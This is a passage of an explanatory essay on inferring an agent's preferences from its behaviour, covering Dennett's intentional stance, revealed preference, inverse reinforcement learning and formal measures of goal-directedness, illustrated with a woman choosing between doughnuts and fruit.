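# The intentional stance and inferring preferences from the behaviour of boundedly rational agents

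## What does it take to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour?

People usually predict one another by assuming that others act sensibly on their beliefs and desires, a strategy the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. An observer can also try to use this assumption in reverse, to infer what someone wants from what they do. Economists do this with purchases, and computer scientists do it with demonstrations of a task, which they call inverse reinforcement learning. The inference is easiest when the agent (the person, animal or machine making the choices) makes few mistakes. Real agents forget, misjudge and give in to impulses, and an observer who cannot tell which of their actions are mistakes will have trouble inferring what they wanted.

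Ana walks to work past a fruit stall and a doughnut stall. She buys a doughnut on eight days out of ten and fruit on the other two. She may like doughnuts better and buy fruit for a change. She may prefer to eat fruit, but the smell of frying usually tempts her into buying a doughnut. Or she may prefer fresh fruit to doughnuts but wrongly believe that the fruit stall sells yesterday's leftovers, so she seldom risks buying it.

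On each account, Ana has an 80% chance of buying a doughnut tomorrow, so someone who only wants to forecast her purchase can ignore the difference. But a friend who wants to help her needs to know which account is right. If she likes doughnuts better, the friend should leave her alone or bring her one. If she is fighting temptation, a route that avoids the doughnut stall might help, though it would only annoy her if she simply likes doughnuts better. If she wrongly thinks the fruit is stale, the friend only needs to tell her that it comes in fresh every morning.

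The friend could try telling Ana the truth. If Ana then switches to fruit, the false belief looks like the right explanation, provided that she is acting on the news and not just being polite. If she keeps buying doughnuts, she may prefer them, be unable to resist them, or not believe her friend. Interpreting even a well-chosen experiment requires some assumption about how Ana's beliefs and desires lead to her actions.

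### Ana's street as a decision process

A belief is something an agent takes to be true, such as that the fruit is stale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, which differs from both a statement of fact and a claim that one thing really is better.

Economists and computer scientists both use the Markov decision process to model choices that unfold over time. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe its parts in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. The model has a set of states, which for Ana describe where she is standing and which stalls are open, and a set of actions, here buying a doughnut or buying fruit. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. If the fruit seller stays at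 home one day in twenty, Ana has a 5% chance of finding only doughnuts tomorrow. (The word "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect this chance once the present ones are given.) The value of a reward is multiplied by a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, for each day that Ana has to wait for it. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, representing how much the agent values taking that action in that state.

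A policy is a full description of what the agent does in every situation. With both stalls open, Ana's policy is a doughnut with probability 0.8 and fruit with probability 0.2. The value of a policy is the total reward that an agent can expect from following it, with later rewards discounted:

V = E[ r₀ + β·r₁ + β²·r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and E stands for the average over everything left to chance. Regret, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define it, is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy in question.

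Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the reward function. Let both stalls open every day and let β be 0.9. Suppose that Ana prefers fruit, with a reward of 1 for fresh fruit and 0 for a doughnut. Eating fruit every day is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. Her own policy is worth a fifth of that, so her regret is 8. Now swap the rewards. The same purchases are worth 8 and her regret is only 2. A helper who decides what she eats faces these stakes:

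| What Ana gets each morning | Regret if she prefers doughnuts | Regret if she prefers fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Always a doughnut | 0 | 10 |
| Her usual mix | 2 | 8 |
| Always fruit | 10 | 0 |

The right-hand column covers both the case where Ana gives in to temptation and the case where she thinks the fruit is stale. She wants the same thing in both cases but fails to buy it for different reasons.

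The 2 in the table is open to dispute. Rawat and Rust point out that in a process of this kind the best policy generally picks a single action in each state, so if Ana prefers doughnuts, her two fruit mornings look like lapses. Economists usually suppose instead that she is responding to something the observer cannot see, such as a passing wish for something tart, in which case she may have no regret.

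### Why a prediction is not enough

A helper who copies Ana's policy chooses exactly as well for her as she does for herself. To do better, the helper needs to know which column of the table applies. Armstrong and Mindermann give this as one reason to infer a reward function instead of imitating behaviour. Another is that a reward function can carry over to new environments. If Ana moves to a town with a juice bar and a bakery, her old policy doesn't specify what to order for her there, but a reward function that covers sweetness, freshness and price still ranks the options.

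Governments face the same problem when they consider a policy that nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that it is hard to tell from past data what a cut would do. In a 2022 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences from how they owned and traded cars under the high tax, then simulated the market under other taxes. In the simulation, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide. A sales forecast could not have supported the claim that people would be better off, because that depends on what they prefer.

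Rawat and Rust's other large example is Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24%.

Research that infers preferences from behaviour relies on the assumption that people mostly choose what they prefer. If a driver takes a long route because she doesn't know about a shorter one, this assumption would lead us to infer that she prefers the long route.

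Satisfying a preference is also not always the same as making someone's life go better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's choices also express their concern for others, sense of justice and commitments to tradition. Ana might buy doughnuts all year because the seller is her cousin and business is slow. A helper who then gave her a supermarket doughnut would have misunderstood why she bought them.

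### Bounded rationality

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon challenged the premise that people choose what they prefer. He criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant to his choice, has stable and well-organised preferences, and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations, or could make them, in situations of any complexity. He wanted a theory of choice for "organisms of limited computational ability", a phrase from his 1953 draft of the paper for the RAND Corporation. The subject later became known as bounded rationality, which means choosing with limited information, attention, memory or computation, and so making errors.

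One of Simon's examples is a man selling his house. Offers arrive one at a time, and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer above it. Both $16,000 and $25,000 are satisfactory to him. An observer who saw him accept $16,000 would be wrong to conclude that he didn't value the extra $9,000 a later buyer might have offered.

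Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By searching only for clearly won positions, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried. A player who searches this way is looking for what Simon called a "good" move rather than the best one, and will sometimes miss a win. Observers wouldn't infer from the miss that the player wanted to draw, because they already know that chess players want to win.

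When an agent settles for the first satisfactory option, its choice depends on the order in which it meets the options. If the doughnut stall comes first on Ana's walk and either snack will do, she may buy doughnuts on most mornings even though she ranks fruit higher. Whether this counts as an error depends on the standard. Given the trouble of walking on and comparing, stopping early might be sensible. Simon counted an organism's limits among its constraints, and he asked theorists to make clear which level of rationality they had in mind. Regret, as defined above, uses the stricter standard because it is measured against the choices of someone with no such limits.

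### Random slips and systematic errors

The pattern of an agent's errors matters more to an observer than their number. Suppose Ana sometimes stops at the wrong stall through inattention, but she chooses correctly more often than not and her errors on different days are independent. Over a thousand mornings, whatever she buys more often is what she prefers. Temptation, however, pushes her the same way every time. If it led her to buy doughnuts on eight hundred of a thousand mornings, the observer would only become more confident in the wrong conclusion about what she prefers.

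Many human errors are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann mention time-inconsistency (planning one thing and doing another when the moment comes) and loss aversion (minding a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain), along with the forgetting, short-sighted planning and false beliefs that come from limited mental capacity. They also cite an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. An economist who took those bids as a measure of people's preferences would partly be measuring the effect of the digits.

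### Revealed preference

The older attempt to infer wants from choices is the theory of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938 with a proposal to "start anew" and define preference through choice, without reference to mental states. How far he meant this is disputed. *Not a behaviorist* (Moscati, 2019) finds that from around the middle of that year he favoured an ordinal-utility approach, in which utility numbers record only the order of a person's preferences. The theory's main condition is the weak axiom. As the philosopher Daniel Hausman states it in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a person who chooses x when y is available never chooses only y from any set that includes x. From choices that satisfy this axiom, an economist can construct a ranking that covers every pair of options and has no cycles. Ana sometimes takes one option and sometimes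 the other when faced with the same two stalls, so the construction treats her as indifferent between them and ignores the fact that she chose one on eight days and the other on only two.

Hausman's main objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She is alive, so his options include eloping with her. If choice defines preference, he preferred death to eloping. A defender can answer that economists use "preference" as a technical term for whatever ranking fits a person's choices. Hausman replies that they do not stick to this usage and could not explain much if they did. For example, shares in private prisons rose sharply when Donald Trump won the presidency, because his opponent had proposed closing the prisons. To explain the rise, economists have to mention what investors believed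 as well as their preference for higher returns.

The technical definition is especially unsuitable for a helper because it implies that Romeo got what he wanted and that, in the case where Ana is wrong about the fruit, she is content with her doughnuts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists never followed Samuelson's radical proposal, and today they use the formal results to derive rankings from observed choices and to test whether people choose consistently.

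Because behaviour depends on both beliefs and preferences, an observer has to assume something about one to learn about the other. In professional tennis, it is reasonable to suppose that a server wants to win the game. From this and some restrictions on the form servers' beliefs could take, Anderson and colleagues (2025) worked out what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. Rawat and Rust, who report the study, also describe the common assumption of rational expectations, which is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Economists who accept it can treat beliefs as known and concentrate on inferring rewards. In Ana's case, this assumption would rule out the false belief about the fruit before anyone had looked at any purchases.

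Both methods assume that the agent acts well on its beliefs and desires, which temptation puts in doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the observer also drops this assumption without replacing it, every reward function is compatible with Ana's behaviour. So what must an observer assume to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, and what could justify that assumption?

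## How does the intentional stance attribute beliefs and desires?

The intentional stance starts from the assumption that the agent is rational. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, compared it with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do, using a chess-playing computer as his main example.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In principle, a chess player could use physics to predict a computer's next move. She would need to know the state of every circuit and trace the energy from her keystrokes through the machine until it printed a reply. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It applies to anything that obeys the laws of nature, but a computer has far too many parts for it to be practical, so people mostly use it for breakdowns. For example, someone who doesn't know chess can still predict that an unplugged computer won't reply.

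She could instead take the design stance, reading the program and carrying out its instructions by hand. She would then ignore the materials and assume that each part will do its job, so her predictions would fail if something broke. A typist takes the same stance when she expects a bell to ring near the end of the line.

According to Dennett, the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from how they were built. A player can still try to predict the computer's move by taking the intentional stance, which means working out the best move for the computer and expecting it to play that.

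Dennett divides the calculation of the rational move into goals, constraints and information. Suppose a player has left her queen where the computer's rook can take it. She assumes the computer's goals are to win pieces and ultimately to checkmate her. The constraints are the rules of chess and the position on the board, and the information includes where every piece stands. The rational move is to take the queen, so she predicts that the computer will take it. If the queen is bait, and taking it would lose the computer the game four moves later, her prediction depends on how far ahead she thinks the computer looks, and perhaps on what information she thinks it has about her weaknesses.

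A prediction from the intentional stance assumes that the machine is well designed as well as working, so the prediction can fail even when the machine works perfectly. For example, a weak chess program will sometimes overlook the queen.

Dennett didn't think the player had to decide whether the computer really believes anything. She could call what she attributes to it beliefs or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. She can also switch stances. She might treat the machine as a rational opponent during the game, study its design when she wants to improve the program, and turn to physics when it needs a repair.

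### The beliefs and desires a system ought to have

A chess program has one obvious goal, but with people and animals an observer needs some way to choose which beliefs and desires to attribute. Dennett (1981) gave rules for this in *True Believers*. The observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, she predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

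Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun, we would normally assume he knows it is loaded. Dennett admits that the rule attributes too much, since people forget things, and that it leaves out false beliefs. He thinks that attributing a false belief requires an explanation of how it arose, and that this explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. Someone who falsely believes there is a snake on the next barstool also has the true beliefs that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

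For desires, the observer starts with the familiar ones: survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. She then adds desires for whatever the system believes is good for it or is the best means to its other ends. Strange or harmful desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do. Speech lets her attribute much more specific desires. A man can say that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, but nobody could discover this by watching him.

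The observer also starts by supposing that the system is perfectly rational, and lowers her estimate of its rationality as the evidence requires. Dennett wrote in 1971 that when a prediction about someone fails, people usually suppose first that he hadn't heard or seen something, or that he cares about different things. They question his rationality only after that.

An observer who applies these rules to Ana will favour one of the three accounts before testing any of them. She passes the fruit stall every morning, so the observer assumes she knows the fruit is fresh. If she knows this and is rational, she mostly buys doughnuts because she mostly prefers them. The observer would attribute to her the false belief that the fruit is stale only if there were a history to explain it, such as a neighbour's bad experience with a peach. The observer considers temptation last, because it counts against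 her rationality. This may be a sensible order in which to consider explanations of people in general, but it is not evidence about Ana. But under one of the rules for desires, the observer should also attribute to her a desire for fruit if she believes that fruit is better for her. The rules don't settle which of her desires is stronger, and an observer who uses her purchases to find out has to assume again that she buys what she prefers.

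Dennett justifies starting with rationality by appealing to natural selection. He imagines travellers who find unfamiliar things moving about on a distant planet. If these things evolved, they will tend to respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. The travellers can work out what the creatures need, what threatens them and what information would be useful to them, and can attribute beliefs and desires accordingly. Dennett grants that this is circular, since attributing beliefs depends on attributing desires and vice versa. He thinks three things anchor the attributions: the creatures' needs, the regularities in their behaviour, and the assumption that selection has designed them well.

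These anchors are more reliable for some desires than for others. They give an observer good reason to think that Ana wants to eat and to avoid being run over, but much less reason to think that she prefers one snack to another. Natural selection would explain a taste for sugar equally well whether Ana welcomes it or wishes she could resist it.

### The lectern

These rules seem loose enough to fit anything. Dennett raised this objection himself in *True Believers*, which he gave as a lecture in Oxford, using the lectern in the room as his example. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay where it was, as the lectern does. If successful prediction is enough to show that something has beliefs and desires, then everything has them, including the lectern.

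Dennett answers that attributing a belief and a desire to the lectern adds no predictive power. Everyone in the room already knew that it would do nothing, and he had chosen the belief and desire to fit. But if a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, an observer who assumes that it wants to eat and to avoid the cat can predict which way it will run, without having studied mice or their brains.

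This answer depends on what the observer knows and what other methods she could use. An engineer who understands how a thermostat works doesn't need to think of it as wanting the room to be warm, though her neighbour might find the idea useful. It would be odd if whether the thermostat had desires depended on which of them was observing it.

### Nozick's Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this point by imagining Martians who understand people as well as clever engineers understand thermostats. The Martians know the position of every particle on Wall Street and can calculate, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing value of the Dow Jones index, so they never need to treat anyone as having beliefs. People would then seem to be believers only to observers as limited as themselves.

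Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern in the events they predict. Suppose they watch a stockbroker telephone an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The Martians miss the pattern unless they see what these alternatives have in common.

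He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both listen as Mrs Gardner answers her telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating everything that happens on the way, down to the braking that prevents a collision five miles from the house, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

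Dennett points out a flaw in his own story. A Martian who competes with a human is already treating that human as someone with beliefs and a desire to win. He concludes that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and those they want to learn from. This supports the usefulness of the stance, but his case against Nozick depends on the stockbroker example. The Martians could calculate what would follow from any other way of placing the order, one case at a time, but they have no reason to group the cases together. To show that the grouping is a discovery about the market and not just a convenience for humans, Dennett needs to explain when a pattern is really there.

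### Patterns as compression

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, approached this with six small pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, making five black bars. It also added noise by getting some dots wrong at random, and the amount of noise varied between pictures.

Someone could send one of these pictures by listing the colour of each dot, which would take 900 bits, or by giving the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone finds that description. This criterion relies on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, by which a series is random if nothing shorter than the series will reproduce it.

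Information theory gives the size of the saving. If noise changes each dot with probability p, an ideal code for the exceptions needs about

900 × [ −p·log₂ p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p) ] bits,

plus a few more for the rule. With one dot in a hundred wrong, that comes to about 73 bits. With one in four wrong it is about 730, so the bars still save something, and a viewer can still see them. With half the dots wrong it is the full 900. The same program made Dennett's noisiest picture, but knowing about the bars no longer shortens the description, and on his criterion the pattern has gone.

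The criterion also improves on Dennett's answer about the lectern, because it doesn't depend on what the audience knew. "It stays where it is" already describes everything the lectern does. Adding a belief about the civilised world and a desire to remain at its centre makes the description longer without adding any predictions.

Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway, to move from dots to beliefs. Each cell is on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who knows the rule and the starting grid can predict every later state exactly. Yet the rule allows small shapes that travel across the grid, and enough of these can form a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program.

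An observer of such a grid is in the position of Nozick's Martians. She could calculate the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Or she could notice that the grid is playing chess, work out White's best move, and look for the shapes that represent it. The second prediction is less certain, since the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the computer, but it takes far less calculation. The chess description is therefore useful to her even though she has complete information about the physics of this world.

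The philosopher Tyler Millhouse accepts that data are compressible only if they contain a pattern, but thinks that Dennett relies too heavily on this idea. Dennett views high-level models as compressed descriptions of a system's detailed behaviour, and he meant this view to support the claim that patterns are real. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse argues that the practice of data science undermines that support. One difficulty seems to arise with the chess-playing grid, where "rook takes queen" is a short description, but nobody can use it to predict the cells without a key that matches shapes to pieces and moves. If the key can be as long as the interpreter likes, she can find a game of chess in almost any large arrangement of dots.

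Millhouse therefore proposes that a pattern is less real the more complex the interpretation it requires, as Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns* explains. One example is a brain scan of a dead salmon, in which researchers found a signal that correlated with taking another's social perspective. They had run the scan to warn other neuroscientists against reading too much into their data. Millhouse's test is stricter than Dennett's, but it still allows some patterns to be more real than others. It would count against an interpretation of Ana that needed a new excuse for each purchase.

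### What Dennett claims

Dennett holds that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. A player can decline to treat a chess computer as rational, but if she does, she will probably lose. In *True Believers*, he writes that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. Having a particular belief means that the interpretation that best predicts the system's behaviour includes that belief.

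This puts Dennett between two other views. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thinks that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. Richard Rorty thinks that the pattern exists only for those who see it. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. You can't find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but if you ignore it, you will make bad predictions about when the object will fall over.

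A thermostat qualifies as a believer by this standard, though barely. Its few "beliefs" could equally be about the water level in a tank, since the same mechanism would control that if it were connected to a tank instead. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat the ability to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and a way to buy its own fuel. With each addition, fewer interpretations fit, until the only reasonable one is that it has beliefs about the temperature of the particular room it is in. He thinks the difference between people and thermostats is vast but only one of degree.

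On this view, Ana prefers doughnuts if the interpretation that best predicts her behaviour includes that preference. Her purchases so far fit all three accounts, but for Dennett the best interpretation must also predict what she would do if she learned that the fruit was fresh, or if the smell of frying didn't reach the street. He also allows that two interpretations might predict her actual and hypothetical behaviour equally well, a possibility that matters most for people who reason badly.

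### Agents and devices

Dennett never specified how well the stance must predict, or how to compare it with the alternatives. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a problem in probability. They describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs. They describe an agent by a goal, and suppose that it takes one of the best actions for that goal except for a fraction ε of the time. An observer who begins with equal credence in the two kinds of description can apply Bayes' rule to what she sees:

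P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the average probability of the observed behaviour across the agents on the observer's list, with each agent weighted by how plausible she found it before seeing the behaviour. M_device is the same average for devices.

A falling stone is classed as a device, because Newton's laws predict its parabolic path directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is hard to classify, because the mechanism "heat when cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at go, is clearly an agent, because "it wants to win at go" is far shorter than its mechanical description, which is a huge list of numbers.

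Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid of walls and four coloured balloons. A device here is a table that gives the next move for each combination of the last move and the contents of the cell ahead. There are about 10¹⁴ such tables without random moves. An agent's goal is to reach a particular one of the four balloons. The figures below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower figure means the description fits better.

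| Path of the triangle | Described as a device | Described as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of d between the columns corresponds to odds of e^d to one. The direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to one. The roundabout path to the blue balloon wastes thirty steps but favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a table of simple reactions would seldom get there. So this method can recognise an agent that makes many mistakes, as long as the mistakes look random.

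Other departures from rationality can mislead the observer. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When each agent on the observer's list had a single fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.1 and the device description 64.5 (lower is better), so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agents on the list to change goals, the agent description's score for the same path fell to 30.3, and the triangle looked like an agent.

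Whether the lectern counts as an agent or a device depends on the starting weights, because "do nothing" and "stay at the centre of the world" both predict its behaviour with certainty, and watching it for longer can't separate them. Orseau and colleagues suggest, as an ideal, giving a description that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ. "Do nothing" is shorter, so the lectern would probably count as a device, for much the same reason that it failed the compression test. This weighting also limits how strong the evidence for an agent can be. A device can be any computer program, including one that works out what an agent would do, so the evidence for an agent over a device can never exceed the length of that program in bits.

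Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. Real systems would need much longer lists of goals and devices, and someone would have to decide what to put on them.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the comparison with devices and ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. They take a utility function U, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does. They then imagine a whole range of agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence, each acting as randomly as its level of success allows. For one choice among n options, such an agent takes action a with probability

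π_β(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

where β is now a measure of how reliably the agent picks the better option, and no longer a discount factor. The measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the predictive advantage of the best-fitting agent in this range:

MEG(U) = max over β of E[ log π_β(a) − log(1/n) ]

with E the average over what the system really does.

In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting agent has β = log 2 and also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

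The score is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect, so a man who gets up at dawn every day scores zero for making the sun rise. Easier goals also tend to get lower scores. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a forty-square grid with a cliff along one edge, where a policy optimal for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8. When they made three squares count as the goal, the optimal policy scored 16.8, because many other policies would also have done well and its success was therefore weaker evidence that it was pursuing anything.

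Ana's purchases have the same odds as the mouse's moves, so she scores 0.19 for the goal of eating doughnuts. She also scores 0.19 for the goal of eating fruit, because the formula allows β to be negative, which describes an agent that tends to pick the worse option. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can be as goal-directed in failing at a goal as in achieving it, and suggest that a minus sign could mark the failures. Ana's score for fruit would then be −0.19, which would show that she seldom eats it but not whether she wants to.

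The lectern's score depends on how the observer sets up the problem. Suppose she counts "stay" and "move" as its two options and always leaves it at the centre of the world. It always stays, so it gets the full 0.69 for wanting to be there. Now suppose that on half of the days she starts it a metre to one side, where moving would bring it to the centre. A desire to be at the centre predicts that it will move on those days and stay on the others. The lectern still stays every day, so its score drops to zero.

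The lectern still gets 0.69 for a desire to stand still. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, if the observer allows such goals. They recommend scoring a system against its effects on its surroundings and leaving out its own actions. For the same reason, they think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative. The measure can therefore exclude the lectern only after the observer has decided which outcomes could count as its goals and has tested it in more than one position.

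### An interpretation for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that without such restrictions no system is excluded. They assume that the observer knows a system's complete policy and looks for a "teleo-environment", which combines the world that the system supposedly believes it is in with a signal for success. The observer may attribute a teleo-environment to the system if the policy is optimal in it, meaning that no other policy has a better chance of succeeding at least once. The supposed world doesn't have to resemble the real one.

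Every system has at least one permissible attribution. For systems that never act at random, McGregor and colleagues prove the stronger result that there is always a teleo-environment for which the system's policy is the only optimal one. They construct it so that any departure from what the system does permanently ruins its chance of success. For example, the lectern can be attributed the belief that moving would make success impossible.

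A policy that involves chance can never be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of policies that don't involve chance and can be optimal only if each of them is too. A system that acts at random can still have a trivial interpretation, such as one in which everything it might do works equally well. If Ana's choice between the stalls is truly random, she can be optimal in this sense only if she has nothing to gain from choosing one over the other. Revealed preference theory also treated her as indifferent.

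This method can also attribute surprising beliefs. Suppose that a system's first move succeeds 90% of the time and takes it to room X, and otherwise fails and takes it to room Y. The rooms look the same, but action A would succeed in X and action B would succeed in Y. If the system only needs to succeed once, it should always do B, because its choice only matters if the first move failed and it is in Y. An observer could therefore describe it as certain that it is in Y, though it is usually in X. McGregor and colleagues show that the attributed beliefs can follow Bayes' rule from one step to the next, as long as they include the assumption that the system has not yet succeeded.

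They present their theorem as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues. If an agent is any system whose behaviour is optimal for some goal in some world, then every system is an agent, and behaviour can't reveal which systems are agents. Orseau and colleagues got definite answers because they allowed only four goals in a grid they already knew, and gave each goal a weight in advance. Their results are informative about the triangle to the extent that those choices were reasonable.

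McGregor and colleagues recognise that their framework leaves out an important part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. They have no way to rank the attributions the framework permits, and they doubt that anyone will learn much by supposing that a system believes it must do exactly what it does. They suspect that a ranking will have to account for bounded rationality, which they say they have only begun to address.

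## What does the intentional stance say about an agent that reasons badly?

The intentional stance starts by assuming that people are perfectly rational. In *True Believers*, Dennett took this to mean that they believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never believe two things that contradict each other. He wrote that irrationality raises "particularly knotty problems of interpretation", but he set these aside and didn't explain how an observer should revise the assumption when someone does something foolish.

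This matters mainly if people often reason badly. An observer who treats bad reasoning as a last resort will then explain one error after another by inventing a false belief or an odd desire, and will end up describing someone who reasons perfectly from strange beliefs and desires.

Psychologists have found problems that nearly everyone gets wrong. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) describes one that Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird studied. They showed people four cards, each with one half covered, and asked which covered halves they would have to see to find out whether a circle on the left always went with a circle on the right. The correct choices are the covered halves of the card that shows a circle on the left and the card that shows no circle on the right, because a circle under the second card's cover would break the rule. In one group of 128 university students,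 only five chose these two.

The errors followed a pattern, since the two most common wrong answers both left out the card with no circle on the right. But 22 out of 24 people got it right when a rule with the same logic was about sealed envelopes and the stamps on them. So an observer has to know which problems these people find hard, and can't describe them just by lowering a single estimate of how rational they are.

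### The boy at the lemonade stand

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011, first published in 1981) describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. Stich supposes that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Dennett had said that people question someone's rationality only after considering what that person knows and wants. Stich thinks this is wrong about familiar mistakes, where bad reasoning is the first explanation that comes to mind.

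Another of Stich's examples is an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand. Or perhaps he forgot to allow for the gravity of a nearby asteroid, even though he could see it through the window. People often give explanations like these, but neither makes sense if the astronaut believes everything that follows from his other beliefs.

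Desires cause similar trouble. Smith is allergic to chocolate and knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives. He stares at a chocolate bar for a minute, then buys it and eats it. Stich says that Smith's desire is irrational, so an ideally rational Smith couldn't have it. An observer might instead say that there is nothing wrong with wanting chocolate and that Smith's mistake was to give in, or that he likes chocolate enough to put up with the hives and made no mistake. As with Ana's doughnuts, the behaviour fits both of the observer's explanations, even though we know that Smith was aware of the consequences.

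### The hard line

Stich finds two ways of dealing with people who reason badly in Dennett's work, often in the same paper, and calls them the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, we keep the ideal of perfect rationality and stop describing people in terms of beliefs and desires where they fall short of it. Dennett wrote that if a man contradicts himself, an observer can doubt that he means what he says or attribute irrational beliefs to him, but neither description is stable. The observer may have to fall back on the design stance and study how he works, as people sometimes do with the insane.

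Stich replies that there is nothing incoherent about a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. The hard line would also rule out some good excuses. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. His data implied an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble, but nobody could have known that the data implied it without a theorem that a professor proved six months later. A perfectly rational Oscar would have believed the equation anyway, but we wouldn't blame the real Oscar for failing to believe it.

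Dennett's order of explanations works better for Otto, whose job is to remember a short list of rules. One rule is to order an evacuation of the building if a red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. If Otto says he saw the light and remembered the rule, but it never occurred to him to give the order, we will suspect he was asleep or had a sinister motive. Stich thinks we look for hidden beliefs and motives here because we can't imagine making such a mistake ourselves.

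Dennett accepted that the intentional stance can't in principle predict lapses. A chess player might predict that once she moves her queen, her opponent will forget about her knight. Dennett regarded this as a loose generalisation about human frailty, and thought a rigorous version would belong to the design or physical stance. Stich objected that psychologists describe errors of reasoning in terms of what people believe, so on the hard line their research would make no sense.

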